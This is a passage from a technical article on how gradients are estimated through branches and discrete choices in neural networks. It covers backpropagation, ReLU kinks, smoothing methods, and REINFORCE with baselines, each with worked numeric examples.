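# How gradients pass through branches and discrete choices in neural networks

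## What backpropagation computes and where a discrete choice stops it

A neural network learns by gradient descent. A training program measures the network's error as a single number, the loss, and calculates how fast the loss would change with each parameter. These rates make up the gradient, and backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing it. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training this way relies on small changes in a parameter producing small changes in the loss.

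Many networks make discrete choices, which are steps whose output is one of a finite set of options, with nothing in between. A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A quantised network rounds each weight to one of a handful of permitted values. A language model picks the next token from a vocabulary, and a game-playing program picks a move. Training has to set the parameters of the part of the network that makes the choice, but ordinary backpropagation gives a derivative of zero for them.

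### The backward pass

Backpropagation works on a computation graph, which records the operations linking inputs and parameters to the loss in one run of the network. In *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, Blondel and Roulet (2024) describe any program that halts as such a graph. Each node is an operation together with its output, and an edge runs from a value to every operation that uses it. The forward pass evaluates each node after the nodes it depends on and stores the results.

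Backpropagation combines the local slopes using the chain rule. If a affects the loss L only through p, the derivative of L with respect to a is the derivative of L with respect to p times the derivative of p with respect to a. The backward pass starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and visits the nodes in reverse order. For each operation that used a node's value, it multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the operation's output by the operation's local slope. The sum of these products is the derivative of the loss with respect to the node's value.

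Suppose a network has a parameter a = −1.386. It computes p = sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) = 0.2, and the loss is (p − 0.45)² = 0.0625. Backpropagation starts from the loss, whose slope with respect to p is 2(0.2 − 0.45) = −0.5. The slope of p with respect to a is p(1 − p) = 0.16. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss with respect to a, which is −0.08, so a small increase in a lowers the loss.

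Kakade and Lee (2019), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, recall the classical result that, for programs built from additions and multiplications, computing the function and all its partial derivatives takes at most five times as long as computing the function alone. This factor does not grow with the number of parameters, which is why it is practical to train networks with billions of them. However, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path, so a single zero stops any gradient from reaching earlier parameters along that path.

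### Flat outputs and sudden jumps

The simplest discrete step is a threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If the input moves from 0.30 to 0.31, the output stays at 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at 0, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. The backward pass therefore multiplies the derivative arriving from the loss by zero, so any parameter that affects the loss only through the threshold gets a gradient of zero.

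Gradient-based learning is impractical with a hard threshold because the function is flat on both sides of its step. A lack of smoothness alone does not prevent learning. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, point out that deep networks train well with rectifiers, which output max(0, u) and so have a sharp corner at zero. A rectifier still has slope 1 on one side of that corner. They give the threshold's flatness as the reason researchers moved decades ago from hard-threshold neurons to sigmoid ones.

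An argmax picks the option with the highest score, so it behaves like a threshold with more outcomes. Given the scores 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, it picks option 1. Raising the second score to 1.95 doesn't change the pick, but raising it past 2.0 switches the pick to option 2. The slope at 1.9 is zero, so it can't be used to predict that switch.

Sampling a discrete value also stops the gradient, even though the probabilities involved vary smoothly. To output 1 with probability p, a program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is below p. Suppose p is 0.2 and the draw is 0.63. The output is 0, and it would still be 0 if p were 0.21 or 0.5. Once u is fixed, the sampler is a threshold, and its slope in p is zero.

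Over many draws, though, the output averages to p, and the slope of that average is 1. Averaging the slopes from separate backward passes through the sampler still gives 0, however many passes are run. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that a derivative and an average can be swapped only if the result of each draw is a continuous function of the parameter. A step function is not continuous, so the swap is invalid here.

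### Three kinds of choice

Backpropagation returns zero to the chooser in several situations that have less in common than it seems, and people often run them together.

Sometimes the program chooses a branch deterministically, running one piece of the network if a score is at least zero and another if it is not. For a given input, the loss as a function of the score is flat on either side of the threshold, so zero is the correct derivative on both sides. Blondel and Roulet call such derivatives "uninformative", which seems right because they don't indicate whether the loss might be lower on the other side.

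A network can instead sample a choice internally and carry on computing. Bengio and colleagues study gates that do this. Each gate outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that the network computes. A 0 can switch off a large block of the network, which then needs no computation for that input. Running only the parts of the network that it selects for each input is called conditional computation. The loss now varies between runs on the same input, so it makes sense to minimise the expected loss, which is the average over the random choices, weighted by their probabilities. This average can change smoothly with the gate's probability, even though the loss in a single run jumps when the gate's output changes. A gradient of zero through the gate is therefore wrong for the expected loss.

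A random choice causes the error only when its probabilities depend on the parameter. *Branches of a Tree* (2023), a paper on differentiating simulations in particle physics, compares two small random programs. Standard automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative when the parameter has no influence on the random choice, but a wrong one when the parameter changes the probabilities, because the software ignores that influence. Dropout, a common training technique that multiplies units by random zeros and ones, avoids the error as long as the dropping probability is a constant.

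Finally, the choice may be scored outside the network, as when a test suite grades a language model's answer, or a program plays a move and eventually wins or loses. The graph then ends at the choice, and the score comes back as a number without a derivative, from a process that may be discontinuous or unknown. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) shows that learning from such rewards is the same mathematical problem as estimating any other gradient of an average over sampled outcomes. The policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions or tokens, supplies the probabilities, and the reward with its sign reversed replaces the loss.

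The same formula therefore applies to an internal gate and an outside score, but the training program has different information in each case. With an internal gate, every operation after the choice is known, so the program can rerun the network with the gate set the other way or compute the slope of the loss with respect to the gate's output. With an outside score, the program usually has only a single number for the action the model took. Some methods in later sections need the slope, so they can't be used with an outside score.

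Ordinary pretraining of a language model is none of these cases, even though tokens are discrete. Blondel and Roulet note that the context used to predict each next token comes from the training text, never from the model's own output. The model assigns a probability to the actual next token without sampling, so backpropagation is enough.

### The exact gradient, and a small example

If the network takes option y with probability p(y) and the loss is then L(y), the expected loss is the sum of p(y)L(y) over all options.

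Parameters that act only after the choice, such as the weights inside an expert, affect L(y) and leave p(y) alone. Their gradient is the average of the gradients from individual runs, so one backward pass through one executed run gives a fair sample of it. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) makes the contrast for a graph with a single sampled node: sampling estimates the gradient for these later parameters easily, and the difficulty is all in the parameters of the distribution that produced the sample. For those the exact gradient is

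gradient of the expected loss = Σ L(y) × (gradient of p(y)), summed over all options y.

This is not an average over runs, because the gradients of the probabilities are not probabilities. Some are negative, and they add up to zero, since when one option becomes more likely the others must become less likely. Adding 10 to the loss of every option therefore doesn't change the overall gradient. It depends only on the differences in loss between options, which can't be computed from a single run because that gives the loss of only one option.

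A parameter can also both change the probabilities of a choice and be used directly in the computation that follows. Schulman and colleagues prove that its gradient is then the sum of two terms. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the first as the parameter's influence through the sampled nodes and the second as its direct influence through differentiable paths. A plain backward pass on one run computes only the second term.

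*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy problem to illustrate what a badly chosen gradient can do, and later sections return to it. A gate h equals 1 with probability p = sigmoid(a) and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (h − 0.45)². The loss is 0.55² = 0.3025 if the gate opens (h = 1) and 0.45² = 0.2025 if it stays shut (h = 0), so keeping it shut is better by 0.1.

The expected loss is 0.3025p + 0.2025(1 − p), or 0.2025 + 0.1p. It falls steadily as p falls, so the best policy is p = 0, a gate that never opens. For the gradient in a, the formula of Bengio and colleagues for a sigmoid gate gives

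p(1 − p)(0.3025 − 0.2025) = 0.1 × p(1 − p).

At p = 0.2 the gradient is 0.016. Because it is positive, gradient descent lowers a and closes the gate a little further. The gradient shrinks as p approaches its best value, and is about 0.001 at p = 0.01.

The three-number chain from earlier had the same a, sigmoid and target, but its gradient was −0.08, which has the opposite sign. The chain passed the fraction 0.2 itself into the loss, which is lowest when the fraction equals the target of 0.45. A gate that outputs only 0 or 1 can never match that target, and its average loss is higher when it opens 45% of the time than when it stays shut. Minimizing the average loss therefore moves a in the opposite direction from minimizing the loss of the average output.

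### Why one run per option is too many

The exact gradient is a sum with one term for each option. Each term requires its own L(y), which takes a run of everything downstream of the choice. Two options take two runs, which is manageable, and a layer that picks one of eight experts takes eight. If 32 layers each pick one of eight, there are 8^32 combinations, roughly 8 × 10^28. An answer of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible versions. Blondel and Roulet conclude that exact gradients are seldom used in practice, since even a few options are a problem when each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

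Conditional computation skips most of the network to save compute, but calculating the exact gradient requires running the skipped parts as well.

So a training program uses a gradient estimator, a quantity it computes from one or a few runs, in place of the exact gradient. The estimator's two most important properties are its bias, which is the gap between its average and the exact gradient, and its variance, which measures how widely it scatters around that average from run to run.

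In the toy gate at p = 0.2, the true gradient is 0.016. An estimator that always returned the chain's −0.08 would have zero variance but a bias of −0.096, and every step would open the gate further when it should be closing it. An estimator that returned 1.016 half the time and −0.984 the other half would be unbiased, but its variance would be 1 and half its draws would have the wrong sign. Averaging independent runs divides the variance by the number of runs, so it would take about 3,900 of them to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself.

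Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because, with a suitable optimiser, they allow a guarantee that training converges. They want low variance because it permits larger steps and so faster training. Their survey covers only continuous distributions, but these two definitions also apply to discrete ones. They add that biased estimators can still be useful but need more care. Users of the methods below mostly disagree about how much bias to accept for a given reduction in variance.

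Those methods handle the zero gradient in four ways. The simplest is to differentiate only the branch that ran, which trains that branch but gives the decision no training signal of its own. Score-function methods, known as policy gradients when the choices are actions, sample a choice, measure the loss or reward, and adjust the choice's probability accordingly. A straight-through estimator makes the hard choice in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. A relaxation replaces the choice with a smooth function, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the resulting, somewhat different network.

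## Differentiating only the branch that ran

When a program has branches, most software for training neural networks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, differentiates only the operations that ran in a given forward pass and treats the choice of branch as fixed. TensorFlow's official guide, *Automatic Differentiation and Gradients*, calls the record of those operations a "tape", which the backward pass follows in reverse.

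Differentiating only the branch that ran takes little compute because it follows just one path through the program, however many there are. Most layers of a typical network are continuous functions, and for these the gradient is correct almost everywhere. The serious errors occur in programs whose output jumps when they switch branches.

### An if statement and a loop

Take a program with one input x and three parameters c, w1 and w2:

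```
s = c*x - 1
if s >= 0:  y = w1*x
else:       y = w2*x
loss = (y - 5)**2
```

Let x = 2, c = 0.6, w1 = 3 and w2 = 2.5. Then s is 0.2, so the first branch runs, y is 6 and the loss is 1. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss in y, which is 2(6 − 5) = 2, and multiplies it by x to get a slope of 4 for w1. The multiplication by w2 never ran, so w2 gets a slope of zero. The parameter c also gets zero, because the program uses s only in the test and not in any operation leading to the loss. Kovalov and Naumann (2025) explain in *Smooth relaxation of discrete structural constructs* that the computation that decides the branch never enters the computation graph.

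The other branch would have given y = 5 and a loss of 0. Lowering c below 0.5 would send this input to that branch, but the gradient with respect to c is zero, so gradient descent does not change c.

The test's parameter, c, can still get a gradient if the branch uses it in its arithmetic. If the first branch computed y = s × w1 × x, the backward pass would reach c through the multiplication by s. That gradient measures the effect of rescaling the branch's output but omits the effect of switching to the other branch.

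Zero is the correct derivative for w2 on this input, since a small change in w2 does not change the loss. Training averages gradients over many inputs, and the inputs that take the second branch contribute to the gradient for w2. If no input takes that branch, w2 never changes, and the same is true of an expert that the router never selects.

Loops work the same way. Suppose a program starts with y = 1 and multiplies y by w for as long as y is below 10. With w = 3, y goes to 3, 9 and 27, and the loop stops after three passes. The tape holds three multiplications, so the backward pass differentiates w³ and returns 3w² = 27. This is correct for small changes in w. At w = 3.2, however, the loop stops after two passes, with y = 10.24. The output falls by about two thirds when w reaches the square root of 10, roughly 3.16. The tape recorded at w = 3 has no information about this drop, and the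 gradient computed from it is positive, which would suggest that raising w raises the output.

Automatic differentiation can miss the derivative of a smooth function because of how a program computes it. Kovalov and Naumann study bisection, which finds the root of an equation by repeatedly halving an interval. To find the square root of 2, a program starts with the interval from 0 to 2, squares the midpoint, compares the result with 2, and keeps the half that contains the root. If the 2 under the root is a parameter, it appears only in the comparisons, so automatic differentiation returns a derivative of 0 with respect to it. The true derivative is about 0.354.

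### Why it works for continuous functions

The rectifier from the previous section, usually called ReLU, is an if statement that tests whether its input is positive. At an input of 3, it runs the first branch, which has slope 1. It would run the same branch at 2.99 or 3.01, so treating the branch as fixed gives the correct derivative. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2021) describes the result as the derivative of the code with "all decision branches frozen". The same reasoning applies to the maximum of two unequal numbers.

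A ReLU deep in a network takes its input from earlier ReLUs, which can output exactly zero over a wide range of parameter values, so its own input can be exactly zero too. It therefore does not follow immediately that the gradient of a whole ReLU network is right except at a negligible set of parameter values. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, drew random weights between −1 and 1 for simple networks of various widths and depths, and estimated how often a network had to compute ReLU(0). For some architectures the probability was clearly above zero.

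A network with two neurons per layer and no bias terms shows how this happens. Each neuron has an even chance of outputting 0, so both output 0 in a quarter of cases, and every later layer then computes ReLU(0). In a ten-layer network, the chance that this happens in at least one of the first nine layers is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. The backward pass still computes the correct gradient, 0, because small changes to any weight leave the network's output at 0. The ordinary chain rule doesn't justify this result, though, because it requires a derivative at every step and ReLU has none at 0.

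Bolte and Pauwels fill the gap with a weaker kind of derivative, which they call a conservative field (later papers say conservative gradient). It assigns one or more candidate gradients to each point. Suppose the parameters move along a path, and at each small step one multiplies the step by a candidate gradient at that point. The products must add up to the actual change in the function, whichever candidates one picks. In symbols, for a path x(t) and a function f,

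d/dt f(x(t)) = v · x′(t) for every candidate v at x(t), at almost every t.

For ReLU, slope times distance, added up along a path, equals the change in output. From −1 to 1, the slope is 0 over the first half and 1 over the second. Each half has length 1, so the total is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1). The slope at 0 doesn't affect the total because it applies only at a single point.

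Conservative fields obey the chain rule, which most older generalisations of the derivative do not, so if every operation in a program has a conservative field, backpropagation returns a member of a conservative field for the whole program. Bolte and Pauwels prove that such a field equals the ordinary gradient except on a set of points with zero volume. Their result requires the function to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that it is continuous and its steepness stays bounded within any limited region. The operations must also belong to a well-behaved class that includes virtually everything in practical networks.

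They also prove that if the steps of stochastic gradient descent shrink at a suitable rate and the parameters stay bounded, the parameters approach points where zero is either a candidate gradient or an average of candidate gradients. This justifies running backpropagation on ReLU networks without changing the software, but it doesn't establish how fast training converges.

### Wrong answers at ties

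Conservative fields allow strange values at isolated points, and real software returns some. Kakade and Lee wrote the function x in three ways:

- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- f₃(x) = 10f₁(x) − 9f₂(x)

All three functions have slope 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 TensorFlow and PyTorch returned slopes of 1, 0 and 10 for f₁, f₂ and f₃. Both libraries use 0 as the slope of ReLU at 0, so both terms of f₂ had slope 0, and the slope of f₃ was computed as 10 × 1 − 9 × 0 = 10.

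No single value for the slope of ReLU at 0 gives the right derivative for every way of writing the function x. A slope of 1/2 would fix f₂ and f₃, but x also equals ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), and the derivative of this version at 0 would be 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 instead of 1. Fixing this version requires a slope of about 0.618, which gives the wrong answer for f₂.

PyTorch's documented rules still lead to these answers. PyTorch uses an elementary operation's derivative where one exists. Where a convex operation has no derivative, PyTorch uses the subgradient of smallest size. A subgradient is the slope of any straight line that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. At 0, the subgradients of ReLU run from 0 to 1, so PyTorch uses 0. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)* read the source code and found the same value. Because PyTorch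 applies the rule to each operation separately, the rule can't correct the derivative of a sum of two ReLUs, and PyTorch still gives 0 for f₂ and 10 for f₃. In TensorFlow, Bolte and Pauwels found a slope of 0 for ReLU at 0, but slopes of 1 and 1/2 for two other ways of writing the same function.

These errors could stop training. If gradient descent on f₂ starts at exactly 0, it stays there, even though f₂ decreases to the left. Bolte and Pauwels call such places artificial critical points. Under conditions like those of their earlier result, they prove that stochastic gradient descent avoids these points for almost every starting point and almost every scaling of the step sizes. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds to a finite set of numbers, so exact ties occur more often.

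Kakade and Lee are more concerned about such cases. They compare them to degenerate systems in numerical linear algebra, which almost never occur exactly but have caused enough trouble that software now handles them carefully. The theorem of Bolte and Pauwels seems sufficient for networks with random initial weights, but less reassuring for an engineering problem whose natural starting point lies on a kink.

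Kakade and Lee also give a repair, an algorithm that picks a random direction and, at every tie, takes the branch that the program would run after a tiny step in that direction. For f₂ at 0, a step to the right gives slopes of 1 and 0 for the two terms, and a step to the left gives 0 and 1, so the total is 1 either way. The algorithm needs at most six times as much computation as running the program, but it requires each branching function in the library to be written in a way that meets a certain condition. The test x ≥ 0 meets it, but the equivalent test x³ ≥ 0 doesn't, because x³ has slope zero at 0, so its first derivative can't be used to tell which branch a tiny step leads to. Bolte and Pauwels object that this condition is extremely hard to check and almost impossible to enforce.

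Getting more information about a kink quickly becomes hard. In *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) prove that finding two different Clarke subgradients of a program is NP-hard even for simple ReLU programs, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases. The Clarke subgradients are the limits of the program's gradients at nearby smooth points, together with all averages of those limits. Ordinary backpropagation returns one conservative gradient, and the amount of computation it needs relative to running the program doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

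### When the output jumps

A function that jumps has no conservative field. A step from 0 to 1 has slope 0 on both sides, so the slopes along a path across it add up to 0, but the function changes by 1.

Suppose a program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if x is below a parameter t and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is t, so its derivative with respect to t is 1. As with the sampler in the previous section, the backward pass returns 0 in every run, so the average over runs is also 0.

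The missing derivative comes from the runs that change branch. If t rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the loss stays the same in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, x lies between the old and new thresholds, and the loss goes from 0 to 1. The average loss therefore rises by 0.01.

If the loss is instead max(0, t − x), it switches branches at the same place. The expected loss is t²/2, and its derivative is t. Each run has slope 1 if x is below t and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is t, which is correct. Runs still switch branches as t rises, but the two branches give the same value at the switching point, so the switch adds nothing to the derivative of the expected loss.

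When there is a jump, the derivative of the expected loss has two parts. The first is the average slope within the runs, and the second is the size of the jump times the rate at which runs cross it. Automatic differentiation computes only the first. In the step example, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

The result can also have the wrong sign. If we subtract 0.5t from the step loss, the expected loss becomes 0.5t, so its true slope is +0.5, but every run returns a slope of −0.5. Gradient descent would keep raising t and increasing the expected loss, and the steady gradient of −0.5 would not look suspicious.

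The toy gate from the previous section follows the same pattern. The loss jumps by 0.1 when the gate opens, but differentiating only the branch that ran gives a gradient of 0 in every run. At p = 0.2, the true gradient is 0.016, so this estimator has no variance and a bias of −0.016.

### Smoothing across branches

One repair is to blur the program's input. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, replace the program's output at a given input with its average over inputs scattered around that point by Gaussian noise. This turns a sudden step into a ramp with a usable slope. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a step of height 1 has slope 4.0 at the jump itself and 0.04 at a distance of 0.3. More noise spreads the signal further, but moves the smoothed program further from the original. (Where a program's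 choices are already random, sampling does the smoothing, as in the score-function methods of the next section.)

The smoothed output is a sum over all paths through the program, with each path's average output weighted by the probability of taking it. Differentiating it requires the slopes of each path's probability and average output. The number of paths doubles with every if statement, so a program with 20 in a row can have about a million. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's tool, DiscoGrad, translates C++ programs and offers two ways to handle this growth.

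The first follows both sides of every branch, represents each variable on each path as a Gaussian distribution, and differentiates the path probabilities. To keep the number of paths manageable, it merges or discards some of them. But if a variable is 0 on one path and 1 on another, the merged path carries a Gaussian centred on 0.5, a value that the original program never produces. A small change in the input can also change which paths are merged, making the gradient jump or even change sign.

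DiscoGrad's other method runs the original program many times with noisy inputs. It averages the ordinary derivatives of these runs, then adds an estimate of the part they miss. At each if statement, it records how close each run came to switching to estimate how densely the runs lie around the switching point. In the step example, about 10% of runs have x within 0.05 of t. That range is 0.1 wide, so the density is 1, and multiplying by a jump of 1 gives the correct derivative. The method needs enough runs at each branch, which is difficult when branches are nested. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger rewrote the nested branches in their test problems as sequences.

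They tested both methods on four problems: timing traffic lights, controlling an air conditioner with a small neural network, setting hotel booking limits and fitting a model of an epidemic. Ordinary automatic differentiation gives nonzero derivatives only for the air conditioner. On that problem, averaging the derivatives of 1,000 noisy runs made little progress at first but came close to the other methods by the end of the time limit.

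The comparison also included a simpler method that adds noise to all the parameters at once and uses only the change in the program's output, without automatic differentiation. On the largest traffic problem, with 1,600 parameters, DiscoGrad's sampling method improved the solution much faster than the simpler method. On the epidemic problem, the simpler method and a genetic algorithm both did better than DiscoGrad's. The advantage of differentiating the program therefore depends on the problem, and seems largest when the effects of many parameters have to be separated.

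For each sample or path, the smoothing methods took about two to several thousand times as long as a plain run, and they typically used 100 or more samples to compute a single gradient.

Smoothing can also fail to produce meaningful derivatives, as Kovalov and Naumann report for blindly smoothing the comparisons in bisection. The smoothed algorithm's derivative agrees with that of the root it computes only if the algorithm satisfies an extra condition, which they found by analysing bisection specifically. For algorithms that are harder to analyse, they speculate that a program could learn the condition.

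### Replaying branches that nearly ran

Another method is meant for continuous functions near a kink. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) presents BEAD, a Python package built on JAX. BEAD runs the program once and records which branch each absolute value or maximum took, along with any alternative within a chosen tolerance. It then reruns the program with each combination of these branches held fixed, and JAX differentiates each rerun as usual. This gives a set of gradients that an optimiser can use to find a direction that works on every nearby piece of the function.

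For example, the sum of max(z, 0) over the three entries of z = (0, 1, −2) has a tie only at the first entry, so it needs two reruns, with gradients (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). With k entries near a tie, it would need 2^k reruns, or more than a million for k = 20. By default, BEAD avoids this for absolute values by using a slope of zero at every near-tie and keeping a single path, which loses information. It has no such shortcut for maxima yet.

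The tolerance is also hard to set. The simplest rule checks whether the number that decides a branch is close to zero. If that number is 100 times the input, an input of 0.01 gives 1, which seems far from zero even though lowering the input by just 0.01 would reach the point where the branch switches. BEAD has a second rule that accounts for this sensitivity, but only to first order.

BEAD treats each branch point as independent, so it can combine branches that never run together. Hückelheim and colleagues give the example t + max(t, 0) − max(t, 0), which equals t. At t = 0 the reruns give slopes of 0, 1 and 2, although the true slope is 1. An optimiser that stops when zero lies within the range of these slopes would stop at t = 0, much as gradient descent stops at 0 on f₂.

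BEAD does help in cases that the "almost every starting point" theorem leaves out. On a small constrained problem that started exactly on a kink, a standard solver failed before completing a step, while a version using BEAD's gradients reached a solution in 18 iterations. On a second problem, BEAD cut function evaluations from 67 to 3. Hückelheim and colleagues present these two problems as illustrations only. They also compared BEAD with their own hand-written derivatives on 424 benchmark problems with 2 to 12 variables. BEAD's results were about as good at the tightest tolerance, but its median evaluation took 3.1 times as long there and 4.6 times as long at the loosest tolerance.

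In a neural network, thousands of ReLUs may be near zero at once, and replaying their branches would produce an unmanageable number of paths. Replaying also wouldn't recover the missing derivative in the step example, because the loss is constant on both branches and both reruns would return a slope of 0.

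## Scoring sampled choices with policy gradients

Score-function methods adjust the probability of each sampled choice according to the loss that follows it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that its updates follow the gradient on average.

### Turning the gradient into an average

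The exact gradient, Σ L(y) × (gradient of p(y)), is not an average over runs, so sampling can't estimate it as it stands. The solution is to multiply and divide each gradient of p(y) by p(y):

gradient of p(y) = p(y) × (gradient of p(y)) / p(y) = p(y) × gradient of log p(y).

The last step holds because the slope of log u is the slope of u divided by u. Putting this back into the sum gives

gradient of the expected loss = Σ p(y) × [L(y) × gradient of log p(y)].

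Each term now has the weight p(y), so the sum is an average over sampled options. A program can draw one option, measure its loss, and multiply the loss by the gradient of log p(y) to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. This is called the score-function estimator because statisticians call the gradient of the log-probability the score. The gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), and this division makes up for how rarely some options are drawn. An option with probability 0.01 appears in about one run out of 100, and its term is then multiplied by 100.

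The estimator uses only the value of the loss, so the loss can be a score computed outside the network. As *The Concrete Distribution* points out, the loss need not be differentiable or even continuous in the sampled choice. Only the log-probability has to be differentiable in the parameters. The program runs only the option it sampled, so conditional computation still saves compute during training. None of the other three approaches combines all these advantages with an unbiased estimate. Straight-through estimators and relaxations, for instance, need the derivative of the loss with respect to the choice and are generally biased.

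Policy gradients also don't require a model of how the environment works. In a game, the probability of a sequence of moves and replies is the product of the policy's probabilities and the opponent's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the opponent's terms don't contain the policy's parameters, so their gradient is zero.

### The binary gate

The toy gate opens (h = 1) with probability p = sigmoid(a), whose slope in a is p(1 − p). If the gate opens, the score is this slope divided by p, which is 1 − p. If it stays shut, the score is −p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which is −p. Both results equal h − p, so the estimator is

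(h − p) × L.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased even for a gate inside a large network with other sources of randomness. They hold the other randomness fixed and average over the gate's two outcomes. The gate is open with probability p, which contributes p(1 − p)L(1), and shut with probability 1 − p, which contributes −(1 − p)pL(0). The sum, p(1 − p)(L(1) − L(0)), is the exact gradient.

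At p = 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.3025 = 0.242 if the gate opens and −0.2 × 0.2025 = −0.0405 if it stays shut. The average is 0.2 × 0.242 − 0.8 × 0.0405 = 0.016, which is the true gradient. However, the standard deviation is about 0.113, seven times the gradient, and 80% of runs give an estimate with the wrong sign. Averaging about 50 runs brings the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

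Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 such gates to recognise handwritten digits, with each gate open about 10% of the time. It misclassified 1.89% of the test images, about the same as the 1.92% for a smaller network with smooth sigmoid gates and a similar compute budget. They found this surprising because the gating part of the network received no backpropagated signal from the loss. The gating part needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network, as expected with such noisy gradients.

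### Baselines

Most of the noise in the toy example comes from the overall level of the loss, which has no effect on the exact gradient. Subtracting a baseline b from the loss removes much of it:

(h − p) × (L − b).

The estimate remains unbiased as long as b does not depend on the sampled choice, because the score averages to zero: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. The same holds for any number of options, since their probabilities add up to 1.

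Some baselines reduce the variance more than others. The variance is the average of (h − p)²(L − b)² minus the square of the true gradient, and only the first part depends on b. Setting its derivative in b to zero gives the best constant baseline:

b = average of (h − p)²L / average of (h − p)².

This is a weighted average of the losses. In the toy example, the open outcome has weight 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128 and the shut outcome has weight 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032, so

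b = (0.128 × 0.3025 + 0.032 × 0.2025) / 0.16 = 0.2825.

With this baseline, an open gate gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and a shut gate gives −0.2 × (−0.08) = 0.016, so every run returns the exact gradient.

| Baseline | Estimate if open | Estimate if shut | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | −0.0405 | 0.113 |
| 0.2025, the loss of the likelier option | 0.080 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 0.2225, the average loss | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
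| 0.2825, the best constant | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0 |

Calculating 0.2825 directly requires both losses, and a program that has both can compute the exact gradient anyway. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the best baseline with two running averages per gate, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. The extra work may bring little benefit, since Williams reports that Peter Dayan's simulations converged only slightly faster with the variance-minimising baseline than with the average reward.

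Having some sensible baseline matters more. Williams considers a unit with two possible outputs whose rewards are always positive, say 0.6 for opening a gate and 0.7 for keeping it shut. Without a baseline, every run makes the sampled option more likely, even when it is the worse one. A streak of openings can push p so close to 1 that the gate almost never samples the better option again, even though the average update lowers p. With any baseline between 0.6 and 0.7, every update makes the better option more likely.

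A common choice of baseline is a moving average of recent losses. This doesn't account for some inputs being harder than others, so a program may also train a small network to predict the loss from the input. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) describes a method called NVIL that subtracts both the average and the prediction. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) instead describes training the baseline functions alongside the model to directly minimise the estimator's variance, which needs no special knowledge of the problem.

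Additional runs on the same input can also supply a baseline. The self-critic baseline is the loss of the highest-scoring option, as in the second row of the table. The leave-one-out method draws several samples and gives each one the average loss of the others as its baseline. With two samples of the toy gate, the estimate is 0.05 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. Its standard deviation is 0.023, compared with 0.080 for two runs without a baseline. *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (2022) cites very strong results for the leave-one-out method in models with discrete hidden variables. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) recommends never using the score-function estimator without at least a simple baseline of this kind. A later section covers similar group baselines in reinforcement learning for language models.

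### Many choices at once

A constant baseline can remove all the variance for the toy gate only because nothing else affects the loss. Suppose a network has 101 independent gates, each with p = 0.2 and the toy loss, and only the total loss is available. For any one gate, the best constant baseline is 0.2825 plus 22.25, the average total loss of the other 100 gates. Subtracting this baseline removes the other gates' average effect, but their total loss still varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4. Multiplying that variation by the gate's own score gives the gradient estimate a standard deviation of 0.16, ten times the gradient. Without a baseline, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 9.

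With n gates, the standard deviation under the best constant baseline is 0.016 × √(n − 1), so the variance is proportional to the number of other gates. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of score-function estimators often grows linearly with the number of sampled dimensions.

The underlying problem is that the program has to work out what all 101 gates contributed from the single number each run produces. If the loss were a differentiable function of the gates' outputs, one backward pass would return a separate slope for each gate. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) makes this comparison for models with hidden variables and states that REINFORCE needs at least D samples for D variables. Such models commonly have dozens of variables.

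A better baseline for one gate could use the actual outputs of the other gates, since the gate doesn't influence them. In this example, it would restore the exact 0.016. But finding the best baseline of this kind generally requires rerunning the network with that gate flipped. Doing this for every gate takes 101 extra runs, which sampling was meant to avoid. Other methods use a relaxation of the network to build a correction with less computation, and the section comparing the estimators discusses them.

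### Stochastic computation graphs

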